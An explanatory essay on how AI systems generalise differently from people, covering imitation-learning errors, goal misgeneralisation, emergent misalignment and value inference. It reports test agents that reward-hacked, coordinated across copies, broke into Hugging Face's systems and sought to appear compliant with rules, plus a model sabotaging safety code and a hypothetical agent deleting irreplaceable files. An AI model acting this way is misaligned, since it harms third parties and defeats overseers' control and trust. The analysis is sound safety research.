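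A different prior would give a much better guarantee. If the learner considered only "multiples of 10" and "odd numbers", the two rules would disagree about all six numbers. The gap would be zero, and a learner that passed the familiar test would also be right about 53 and 90. Familiar tests can therefore support conclusions about unfamiliar cases only if the learner's prior excludes the rules that those tests cannot distinguish.

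The last term, λ, depends on whether any rule the network could learn agrees with people in both kinds of case. Suppose that people's answers in some new situation depend on a bodily feeling, and nothing in the network's input conveys it. Then no rule the network could learn would do well, λ would be large, and training on familiar cases might not help. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that making the two sets of cases look more alike may not be enough when no rule suits both. Researchers can estimate d from examples of both kinds of case without knowing the right answers, but estimating λ requires human answers to unfamiliar cases.

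The theorem gives only an upper bound on error. A large network can represent so many different rules that this bound may be too high to be useful, even when the network generalises well.

### When mistakes create unfamiliar cases

So far the share of unfamiliar cases has been fixed at 5%, but a system that acts can increase it through its own mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies programs that learn a task by copying an expert's actions. Such a program trains on situations the expert gets into, so a mistake may lead it to a situation the expert would have avoided, where it has no examples to follow.

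Suppose two programs each err in 0.1% of steps in the expert's situations, and a run lasts 1,000 steps. The first program's errors stay isolated, so it makes about one per run. In the second, a single error leads into unfamiliar situations where every later step also fails. About 37% of its runs contain no error, but the rest fail on 58% of their steps on average, which comes to about 368 failed steps per run overall. A test confined to the expert's situations would not distinguish the programs, because their error rates there are the same.

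Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the program's expected total cost over T steps, J(π*) is the expert's, and ε is the program's error rate in the expert's situations. Each step costs at most 1. T is squared because an error can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps. With these figures T²ε is 1,000, so the formula doesn't rule out failure at every step. In one sequence task where each answer depends on the one before, the same error rate would produce about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps.

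The effect of a mistake depends largely on whether the program can recover from it. If an expert who took over after any mistake could limit the added loss to u, the program's total extra loss is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches. With u at 5, T at 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, this limit is 5 instead of 1,000. To lower this error rate, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a method in which the program acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and the program trains again on all the examples so far. This makes some unfamiliar cases familiar, but it requires an expert to label them.

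In the older analysis, the number of demonstrations a program needs to copy an expert can grow with the square of the run's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that it can grow only linearly if the program trains on negative log-likelihood, the measure that Centaur's creators used, and uses the same rule at every step. They also assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the program can represent the expert's rule exactly. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer runs did not make their imitators worse relative to the expert.

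These conditions are hard to assume when the expert is human. People vary in what they do, and Foster and colleagues show that with such experts, errors that grow with the square of the run's length can be unavoidable. It is also disputed whether a network can represent the human rule. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of a run when actions vary continuously, as in steering, but more slowly when a program chooses from a fixed list, as language models do with words. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can avoid the exponential growth.

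*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that steady accumulation of independent errors is a useful baseline for language models that carry out long tasks, but not a confirmed law. Runs tend to either go well or go badly wrong. Researchers can't yet reliably predict which, and they can learn little about such a system from its average error rate.

### Equally good networks that disagree

A ceiling shows only what could happen, so it also matters how much networks that pass the same test actually differ. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of the image recogniser ResNet-50 on the same photographs, varying only the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details of training such as the starting weights. The researchers tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on distorted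 versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Blurred by motion | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

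The copies' accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on distorted ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many solutions that do equally well on familiar cases. They distinguish this from failures caused by misleading training data, such as when a skin-cancer detector relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. Misleading data should push every copy towards the same mistake, whereas the mistakes that result from underspecification vary by chance from copy to copy.

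Pairs of copies gave different answers to 16.0% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures. Part of this increase is expected, because inaccurate networks have more ways to disagree. The copies still gave the same answer to 49.1% of ObjectNet pictures but were right about only 25.9%, so an average pair made the same mistake on at least 23% of the pictures. Identical architecture and data had given the copies many of the same priors, but not all. People and networks share neither architecture nor data, so there is less reason to expect their answers to match.

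The same pattern appeared beyond photographs of objects. Ten networks that graded eye disease from retinal images varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training, although that comparison rested on only 287 images. When 100 versions of the language model BERT rated how similar sentences were, the correlation between their ratings and people's ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. The versions differed more in how closely their associations between jobs and gender matched actual employment figures, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. Someone choosing a version by how well its ratings matched people's would have had little idea how much it relied on gender.

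All these models are small by current standards. In the same study, 30 versions of a larger image model, pretrained on far more pictures, disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary photographs and 25.3% of the unfamiliar pictures in ObjectNet. The extra data and size roughly halved disagreement on unfamiliar pictures, but it was still about four times as high as on ordinary ones.

### Goals that training did not separate

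The same problem can affect what a game-playing program pursues. In a new situation, a program may keep its skills but use them for something other than the intended goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same rewards. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end.

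The researchers trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem, so it had generalised by colour instead of shape. Neither choice is wrong in itself, because the training rewards gave no reason to prefer one. In CoinRun, the agent missed the coin much less often when the coin was away from its usual place in just 2% of training levels. This fix was easy because the researchers already knew which two goals they needed to separate.

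In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported a case in which the unintended goal involved another player. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner who knew that order. When they replaced the partner with one who visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly. It had learned to follow the partner, which during training had worked as well as learning the task.

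### From insecure code to hostile answers

Narrow training can also change a language model's behaviour on subjects that the training never touched. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with insecure code and did not warn the user. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a wider set. The original model almost never did. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

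One of their controls suggests how it arises. The researchers used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a computer security class. The model then showed no such hostility. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from what the context implied about whoever was writing it. Secretly giving somebody unsafe code is what a malicious person would do, and in text written by people, malice in one area is associated with malice in others.

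Later experiments produced the effect in other ways. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Researchers at OpenAI found they could change the behaviour by strengthening or weakening a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters. They also largely reversed the effect with a few hundred good examples. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

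These experiments do not show that the models generalise in an alien way. People who learned that a doctor was deliberately giving patients bad advice would also expect him to behave badly in other situations. The models may have learned that expectation from human text and then behaved to match it. A person who wrote insecure code for a day's pay, however, would not normally become hostile to humanity. So a human-like prior about other people's characters can lead to unhuman behaviour if training turns it into a prior about how the model itself should act.

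### Telling values from mistakes

Even a perfect match to what people do would not determine what they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person's behaviour using a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour, including the person's biases and lapses. The result is a policy π = p(R), which specifies what the person does in every situation. An observer sees only π and has to infer both R and p from it.

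Suppose Farah plays chess with her daughter and loses. She may have wanted to win but played badly, wanted to lose and done so skilfully, or had no preference and moved the pieces out of habit. With a suitable planner, each explanation can predict every move she will ever make, so watching more games would not show which is correct. This is because, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy.

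Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and prove that this preference isn't enough. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Any pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour is enough to calculate π, by applying p to R. So no such pair can be much simpler than π itself.
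2. Given π, a very short program can build some absurd pairs. One has a planner that produces π whatever the reward, together with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so that the person never makes a mistake.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Given any pair (p, R), a short program can also reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back. So the opposite values, pursued perversely, are about as simple as the true ones.

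The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, one that can express operations such as "reverse the sign" briefly. The paper also argues, but does not prove, that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each human bias is. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd explanations over the true one. The result on opposite values does not depend on this conjecture.

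An observer needs further assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In its usual form, the probability of an action a is proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is how good the action is for the person and β, which is positive, measures how reliably they choose well. This rules out that Farah is skilfully trying to lose, but it treats her mistakes as random. If she systematically puts off unpleasant tasks, the observer will conclude that she values delay. Other researchers have built particular biases into their models, such as giving too much weight to the present. An observer could also learn how Farah plans from tasks where her aim is known and apply this to other tasks, but this assumes that she makes similar mistakes in both.

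People make such judgements about each other all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share priors that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. The proof supports the need for such priors but does not show where they come from, since evolution could supply some and culture could teach others.

A language model might learn these assumptions from text, where people often say that they regret a purchase or that a friend is deceiving himself. These remarks are also behaviour, so the proof still applies, and the model can use them only if it assumes that sincere regret is evidence of a mistake. Pretraining may well lead a model to make this modest assumption, but such remarks can mislead, because people also rationalise, boast and regret things they were right to do. A system needs to separate people's values from their mistakes when it has to help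 them in situations where they would go wrong, but not when it only has to imitate them.

### Does using moral words correctly take a moral sensibility?

In papers of 1979 and 1981, the philosopher John McDowell gave a reason to expect particular difficulty with moral concepts. He doubted that an outsider could predict which new acts a community would call kind without understanding why its members cared. He was arguing against the view that a word such as "kind" combines a neutral description of certain acts with an attitude of approval, which would let the outsider make the prediction from the description alone.

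McDowell doubted that kind acts must share anything that can be described in value-neutral terms. It can be kind to tell somebody the truth or to keep it from them, to offer help or to let them manage alone. Perhaps only somebody who sees the point of kindness can see what these acts have in common. An outsider who had only memorised the neutral features of past examples would then have no way to tell which new acts were kind. McDowell did not insist that the outsider share the community's admiration for kindness, but he thought they must at least try to make sense of it from the inside.

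He supported this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2, continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and sincerely believes he is going on in the same way. As with "grue", nothing in the earlier examples rules out the pupil's continuation. People normally agree about how to continue because they share reactions and a sense of which things are similar. Moral terms may be harder still for an artificial learner. A robot that misapplies "chair" will find out when somebody tries to sit on the object, but the only check on its use of "cruel" may be the judgement of people who already have the concept.

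Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then agree about many new ones. If kind acts shared no pattern that could be described in neutral terms, this agreement would be inexplicable, because a finite brain has to respond to something. So there must be a pattern, however complicated, and a capable enough learner could find it without being moved by it.

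A defender of McDowell can accept that there is a pattern but say that it depends on human reactions. Funny remarks, for example, may have little in common except that they amuse creatures like us. A learner would then have to share these reactions or model them accurately, including in cases where nobody has yet reacted. Networks can learn from a great many recorded reactions, which an outsider with only a list of acts would lack. McDowell's argument is a good reason to distrust a simple rule that fits past moral judgements, and it is consistent with the finding that models matched people much less closely when researchers reworded moral scenarios. But the argument does not prove that a learner without moral feelings must fail.

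### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Among the solutions that fit their training data, networks tend to find comparatively simple ones, which excludes most gerrymandered rules like "grue". Broader training data also helps by making unfamiliar cases familiar. In the opening example, if broader training reduced the share of unfamiliar cases from 5% to 0.5% and the error on familiar cases stayed within 0.1%, the upper limit on disagreement would fall from 5.1% to 0.6%. The larger image model and the CoinRun levels with a moved coin are evidence that more varied training also improves behaviour in practice.

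Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that a preference for simplicity can also work against human values. Those values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a crude rule that gives the right answer in most training cases may be simpler than the intended one. They draw on a result about Bayesian learning by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. After n training examples, the odds between a simple solution and a more complex but more accurate one are roughly

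log(P_simple / P_complex) ≈ ΔC × log n − ΔL × n

where ΔC is how much less complex the simple solution is and ΔL is how much worse it does on an average example. The learner prefers the simple solution whenever the right-hand side is positive.

Suppose ΔC is 100 and ΔL is 0.001. The learner will select the simple solution until it has seen about 1.4 million examples, and the accurate one after that. If the examples that separate the two were 100 times rarer, ΔL would be 0.00001 and the switch would come after about 190 million examples. So a learner can select the wrong solution even when the right one fits the data better overall. If the two solutions differ only in cases absent from training, ΔL is zero, and more data of the same kind slowly strengthens the learner's bias towards the simple one.

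The formula describes ideal Bayesian learning, and the claim that ordinary training behaves similarly is partly a hypothesis. In one experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, small transformers first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then settled on a more complex one that had memorised the training examples. The formula would suggest this move from simple to complex. Simplicity can therefore favour either good or bad generalisation. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also acknowledge views opposed to their own, that practical testing may be enough to align future models and that understanding how training data shape generalisation may be too difficult.

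In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned in general. Ordinary fine-tuning produced general misbehaviour. To keep the misbehaviour narrow, they had to add a penalty for changes in the model's answers on other subjects, and when they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back towards general misbehaviour. The general solution also needed a smaller change to the weights to achieve a given effect. Limiting the bad advice to medicine was apparently the more complicated change for the network, although it sounds more modest to a person.

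How simple an idea is for a network to represent depends on what the network has already learned. Pretraining on human writing may make a human idea of decency simple to represent. If so, a bias towards simplicity would help good behaviour spread to new cases, as it helped bad behaviour spread in these experiments. Emergent misalignment could be reversed with very few good examples, which is some evidence for this. But those examples and the later tests both concerned matters on which decent people plainly agree, so the results could not show which of several ideas of decency the model had returned to.

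## What would divergence in unfamiliar cases mean for safety?

Grace runs a small architecture practice. She asks an AI agent, a model that can take actions on her computer, to delete old documents to free up space. She has already tried it on her downloads folder, where it removed old installers and duplicate photographs, and she agreed with every choice. But those trials could not separate the rule "delete whatever is old and large" from the rule "delete whatever nobody will need". Harm could follow in four steps:

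1. The agent clears the backup drive, because everything on it is a duplicate. The drawings for a clinic finished nine years ago now exist in only one place. Grace never tested the agent in this situation, which its own action has created.
2. The drawings are old and large, so the agent deletes them too.
3. Grace doesn't check, because she imagines what a sensible assistant would do, and a sensible assistant would have asked about the drawings. She left them out of her instruction for the same reason.
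4. The agent reports that it has freed 400 gigabytes, which looks like success. Grace discovers the loss two years later, when an engineer investigating a crack asks for the drawings.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) use the same instruction as an example of a request with unstated limits. They tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks of this kind. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks, though on average it met about 73% of a task's requirements. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so these figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use. They did not test people, and developers have since released more capable models.

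Such a failure need not come from different values. The agent may not know that architects keep drawings, may know it but not check, or may check and give free space more weight. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures and found that models often acted without looking for available information, such as a calendar conflict. Checking more consistently might prevent many of these failures without changing the model's aims.

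### Predicting a model by imagining a person

People predict each other's behaviour partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) attributes this method's success to shared biology, similar bodies and common experiences. The method works to some extent even for a bee that stings when swatted, since people also fight back when attacked. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) gives people's experience of dealing with human-like intelligence as a reason to build systems that have it.

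Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people form expectations about language models. In 18,972 trials, a person estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers trained a small network to predict these revisions and used it to compare people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. They scored each prediction as

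yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's confidence that it will, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1.

When right and wrong answers had equal weight, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569. When wrong answers had 99 times the weight of right ones (α = 99), which suits someone who would use a model only if at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the difference between GPT-4's and Alpaca's scores is small and comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions.

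The similarity between the scores is more informative. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so scores near 0.38 or 0.39 mean that people would have given each of the eight models about a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. GPT-4 was more capable and made fewer mistakes, but they were no easier to foresee. These models are now old, and people may have since learned more about where such systems fail.

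Grace also can't tell from imagining a person when the method has stopped working, because a careful assistant is just as easy to picture whether or not the agent resembles one. Any warning has to come from other evidence, such as a record of what the agent is doing.

### Which differences matter?

Many differences between people and models are harmless. It hardly matters if a model sorts holiday photographs by texture where a person would use shape. Other differences cause errors that somebody can notice and correct, and their expected cost is roughly

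n × p × c × t

where n is the number of uses per day, p the chance of an error, c the cost of each error, and t the number of days until somebody fixes the problem. Suppose a model handles 50,000 invoices a day and misreads one in 1,000, at a cost of £20 each time. It costs £1,000 a day, so the total is £3,000 if an accountant notices after three days but £730,000 if nobody notices for two years. Errors that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a drawing, are worse because noticing them doesn't help.

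A difference in aims can make all of this harder to control. An accidental error happens only when the right circumstances arise, but a capable system with an unintended aim may bring those circumstances about. If correction would interfere with the aim, the system also has a reason to avoid detection, which makes t longer. The danger also depends on what the system can affect. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin had an unintended aim but could do no harm with it.

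### What did the agents that attacked Hugging Face want?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated for six days at OpenAI. Their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

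The investigators inferred the agents' aims from their chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Most agents appeared to be seeking a passing score. They seemed to expect an automated scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and to be interested in learning how it worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents.

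These counts are approximate. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the classification, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check it carefully. An agent's chain of thought may also leave out some causes of its behaviour.

The agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed their behaviour. One agent declined to take part and a few limited what they did. None tried to alert a person, and the investigators found at most six that considered it. One agent reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

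OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the behaviour mainly to reward hacking. Models had sometimes earned rewards by cheating during training, and they did so more often as training went on. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents cheated mostly where honest work was unlikely to earn a reward.

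Training may also explain why agents helped one another even though this somewhat hindered their own tasks. CyberScoop, a news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had trained the internal model behind most of the attack to persist and to collaborate with other agents. According to OpenAI, the improvised message board was outside the models' usual training distribution, in which they collaborate through an official tool. Collaboration that was useful in familiar cases may have carried over to one where nobody wanted it.

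A missing human prior might explain the attack better. The agents had the concept of a limit, since they described the limits they were breaking, but they may have lacked something like the fear, shame or tiredness that would have made most people stop. This fits the evidence, although people who have these feelings also cheat in exams and follow colleagues into wrongdoing. A good test would compare two models trained with the same rewards, only one of which had a counterpart to shame.

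For now, ordinary reward-seeking is the better supported explanation, because it accounts for which tasks led to cheating and why cheating increased during training. But the evidence about training comes from OpenAI, and the outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose. Both explanations could also be true, since rewards could have given the agents their aim while the lack of a human drive left little to restrain them.

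There were some warning signs before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. People can therefore fail to predict what a model will do even when records that nobody is reading contain useful warnings. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

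### Why do copies fail together?

Suppose 1,000 human assistants each have a 1% chance of misreading an instruction, and their mistakes are independent. About ten will misread it, and hardly ever more than 25. If 1,000 copies of one model have the same 1% chance but always respond alike, the average is still ten mistakes per instruction, but all 1,000 copies misread one instruction in 100 and none misreads the other 99.

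The same problem weakens the safeguard of having one copy check another. If each copy errs with probability p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both err is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two copies of a model each have a 1% chance of making a mistake, the chance that both make it is 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but about 1 in 200 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Copies don't always respond alike, because developers usually add some randomness to a model's choice of words and each copy may see different information. But if a shared prior causes the mistake, asking more copies will do little to reveal it. People also share priors and make some of the same mistakes, although their different experiences make their failures less uniform.

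The Hugging Face incident is suggestive evidence of correlated failure. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, and of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% took part. However, they were reading one another's messages and may have joined because of what others wrote. Shared weights also did not make every copy behave alike, since most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started never used the message board. But once many copies were in a similar situation, most made the same choice.

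### Would an agent with different affordances understand what is at stake?

Minai argues that powerful agents can never share human values completely, because an agent's values depend on how it perceives the world, what drives it and what it can do. Future agents may copy their own minds, sense things that people cannot, and have no experience of ageing. The actions open to them would differ so much from those open to us that we would typically lack the shared way of representing the world that we would need to agree on values, just as we lack one with other animals. For example, an agent that can restart from a saved copy might see little harm in switching off a person's life-support machine.

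He therefore proposes a more modest goal, bounded alignment, in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily the best possible. He compares this with what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals.

Different affordances do not always prevent understanding. Someone who has never walked can still see why an open stairwell is dangerous for a toddler. This evidence is limited because that person shares human drives and most human experiences. The agents in the Hugging Face incident are a harder test because they had no bodies and acted only through software. One had access to a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, and it held back because of the ethical risks. Another refused to approve an email to a researcher because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

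These agents could evidently represent some of what was at stake for people. They failed mostly because that representation only weakly affected what they did, which is not the failure Minai predicts. He could reply that they had learned about human concerns from human writing, while his argument is about autonomous agents that keep learning from their own experience. Such agents might gradually come to represent the world differently. His argument is a good reason to keep testing such agents as they learn, but it doesn't show that they would lose the human concepts they started with.

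Bounded alignment may also be too weak a standard for a widely used system. Suppose 99.99% of decisions are acceptable. A person who makes 100 decisions a day will make, on average, one unacceptable decision every 100 days, while a system that makes a million a day will make 100 every day. If the system consists of many copies with the same fault, those decisions may come all at once.

### Can a system be safe without human priors?

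Safety may not require a shared understanding. A guide dog can refuse to step into traffic without knowing why its owner is crossing the road. Lifts have no values, but engineers make them safe with brakes and weight limits. A developer could forbid an agent to delete a file that has no backup, or to use a password that nobody gave it. When the rules don't settle a case, the agent could ask, and change nothing if nobody answers. Any of these precautions could have saved Grace's drawings.

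Some evidence supports this approach. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from one of its customer products. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its level under simpler research instructions. Better instructions and software can therefore greatly reduce this behaviour without giving a model new priors. OpenAI also found that a separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested.

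But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were explicitly told to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another route. Many of them treated the rule as a condition that the scorer might check, and looked for ways to appear to have met it. A rule in the instructions helps only if training has made the model treat it as a limit on what it does. Controls outside the model don't depend on the model following the rule, but the agents got around several of them.

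Asking when unsure avoids the need to write a rule for every situation. A sensible agent should ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that an action crosses an unstated limit, L is the loss if it does, and c is the cost of asking. If the drawings would cost £50,000 to replace and a question costs Grace £1 of her time, the agent should ask whenever p is greater than 1 in 50,000. An agent that estimates p at 1 in 1,000 will ask, and one that estimates it at 1 in a million will delete the drawings. Both apply the formula correctly, but they begin with different expectations about what Grace would mind.

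An agent also needs to ask the right party. During the attack, one agent asked the other agents for permission to email a dataset's owner, and gave up the idea when one refused. Some agents that considered reporting the breach reasoned that they had no user to tell. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not let models ask questions in their tests, and they describe knowing when to ask as a separate skill. The models' low pass rates therefore don't show how safe they would be if they could ask.

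Refusing to act in unfamiliar cases could also help a great deal. In the earlier calculation, 5% of cases were unfamiliar and overall disagreement could be at most 5.1%. If a system recognised 90% of the unfamiliar cases and passed them to a person, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. If it also passed on 5% of the familiar cases by mistake, people would have to handle about 9% of all cases. That workload might be acceptable for medical decisions but not for sorting email.

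### Does recognising an unfamiliar case need a prior?

Every new case resembles earlier ones in some respects and differs in others, so to recognise a case as unfamiliar, a system has to judge which differences matter. Quine thought every learner needs to be able to make this kind of similarity judgement from the start. When Schröder and colleagues changed "shame" to "shave", they altered one letter and reversed most people's moral judgement. A detector that compared only the wording would have classed the new sentence as familiar.

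Disagreement between networks can reveal some unfamiliar cases without anyone specifying what makes them unfamiliar. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of an image recogniser disagreed much more often about unusual photographs than about ordinary ones. But pairs of copies also often made the same mistake, which comparing their answers could not have revealed.

Mineault and colleagues count knowing what one doesn't know as part of robustness, and suggest that a system should represent its own uncertainty. That uncertainty also depends on a prior. If a learner considers only hypotheses that agree about a new case, it will be certain of the answer even if all of them are wrong.

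Recognising unfamiliar cases requires a prior, but not necessarily the full set of human ones. An unnecessary question usually does much less harm than a disaster, so a fairly crude prior can be useful if it errs towards caution. An agent could ask before doing anything it cannot undo, however familiar the case seems. It can often check whether an action is reversible, for example by looking for a second copy of a file before deleting it.

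The rule is harder to apply to email. Nobody can unsend a message after someone reads it, but an agent that asked before sending every email would be of little use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter give the example of forwarding a project's emails to a new supplier when the thread includes internal comments about pricing. To distinguish that email from harmless ones, the agent needs some idea of what the people involved would mind.

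## Can human priors be built in on purpose, and should they be?

Developers can choose a prior and train a network to have it, instead of leaving the network to pick up priors from human data. Researchers have done this on a small scale for concepts, grammar and vision. Nobody has done it for the drives that may underlie human values, and researchers disagree about whether a faithful copy of those drives would make a machine safer.

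### Turning a prior into training data

Lake and colleagues start from a Bayesian model of the task. For the number game, their method has five steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the model's prior, such as "multiples of 10".
2. Draw a few numbers that it allows, to serve as examples, and some other numbers to ask about.
3. Train a network to judge, from the examples alone, whether the hypothesis allows the other numbers.
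4. Repeat this with 100,000 such tasks.
5. Train the network further on people's answers, and keep the version that best predicts a separate set of human answers.

The first four steps distil the Bayesian model's prior into the network without anyone applying Bayes' rule. Suppose there are 142,000 tasks, each with one example, and half use the rule "multiples of 10" while the other half use "anything from 10 to 80". The first rule allows 10 numbers and the second allows 71, so the example will be 60 in about 7,100 tasks of the first kind and 1,000 of the second. If the network has to judge whether 53 fits the rule in each of these 8,100 tasks, the right answer is yes in 1,000 of them, or 12.3%. The network minimises its average error by giving 53 a probability of 12.3%, which is also what Bayes' rule gives a learner who starts with equal belief in the two rules.

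The researchers tested the result on 51 sets of numbers that they had kept out of the training.

| Model | Correlation with people's answers | Typical error in the predicted share of people saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| Network with both stages | 0.81 | 15 points |
| Bayesian model, fully refitted to human answers | 0.78 | 17 points |
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 | 30 points |
| Network with distillation only | 0.65 | 31 points |
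| Network trained on human answers only | 0.54 | 22 points |

Human answers to 178 sets of numbers were too few to teach a network with 30 million weights how people generalise, but they were enough to correct a network that already had a reasonable prior. The network trained only on human answers apparently learned roughly how often people say yes, which kept its errors fairly small, but not which numbers they say yes to.

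Refitting only the Bayesian model's prior raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.67. Also letting each hypothesis make some of its numbers more likely than others raised it to 0.78. Most of the network's improvement over the original model therefore came from fitting human answers with fewer restrictions, and using a network added a little more. Fitting human answers also shifted the network towards simpler rules. Given the numbers 66 and 78, the rule "even numbers" had a weight of 0.46 in the fit to the network's answers, whereas the original model gave that rule a probability of 0.05.

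In another task, made-up words stood for colours or for ways of arranging them, and people had to work out the meaning of new phrases. Data from 166 people were enough to give the network some human mistakes, such as assuming that each word adds exactly one colour. This assumption accounted for 24% of people's errors. It accounted for 10% of the network's errors before training on human answers and 44% afterwards, so training overshot the human share.

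These results are good evidence that a small behavioural dataset can be valuable once a suitable prior is in place, but weak evidence about pretraining at scale, because the network that trained only on human answers started from random weights. A large language model starts with priors it learned from trillions of words, and Centaur's creators could fine-tune one directly on human choices. Lake and colleagues accept that such a model handles more tasks and has more background knowledge, but nobody controls what it learned in pretraining, so its successes are harder to explain. Their own method first requires a Bayesian model, which psychologists can write for rules about numbers but nobody has written for kindness.

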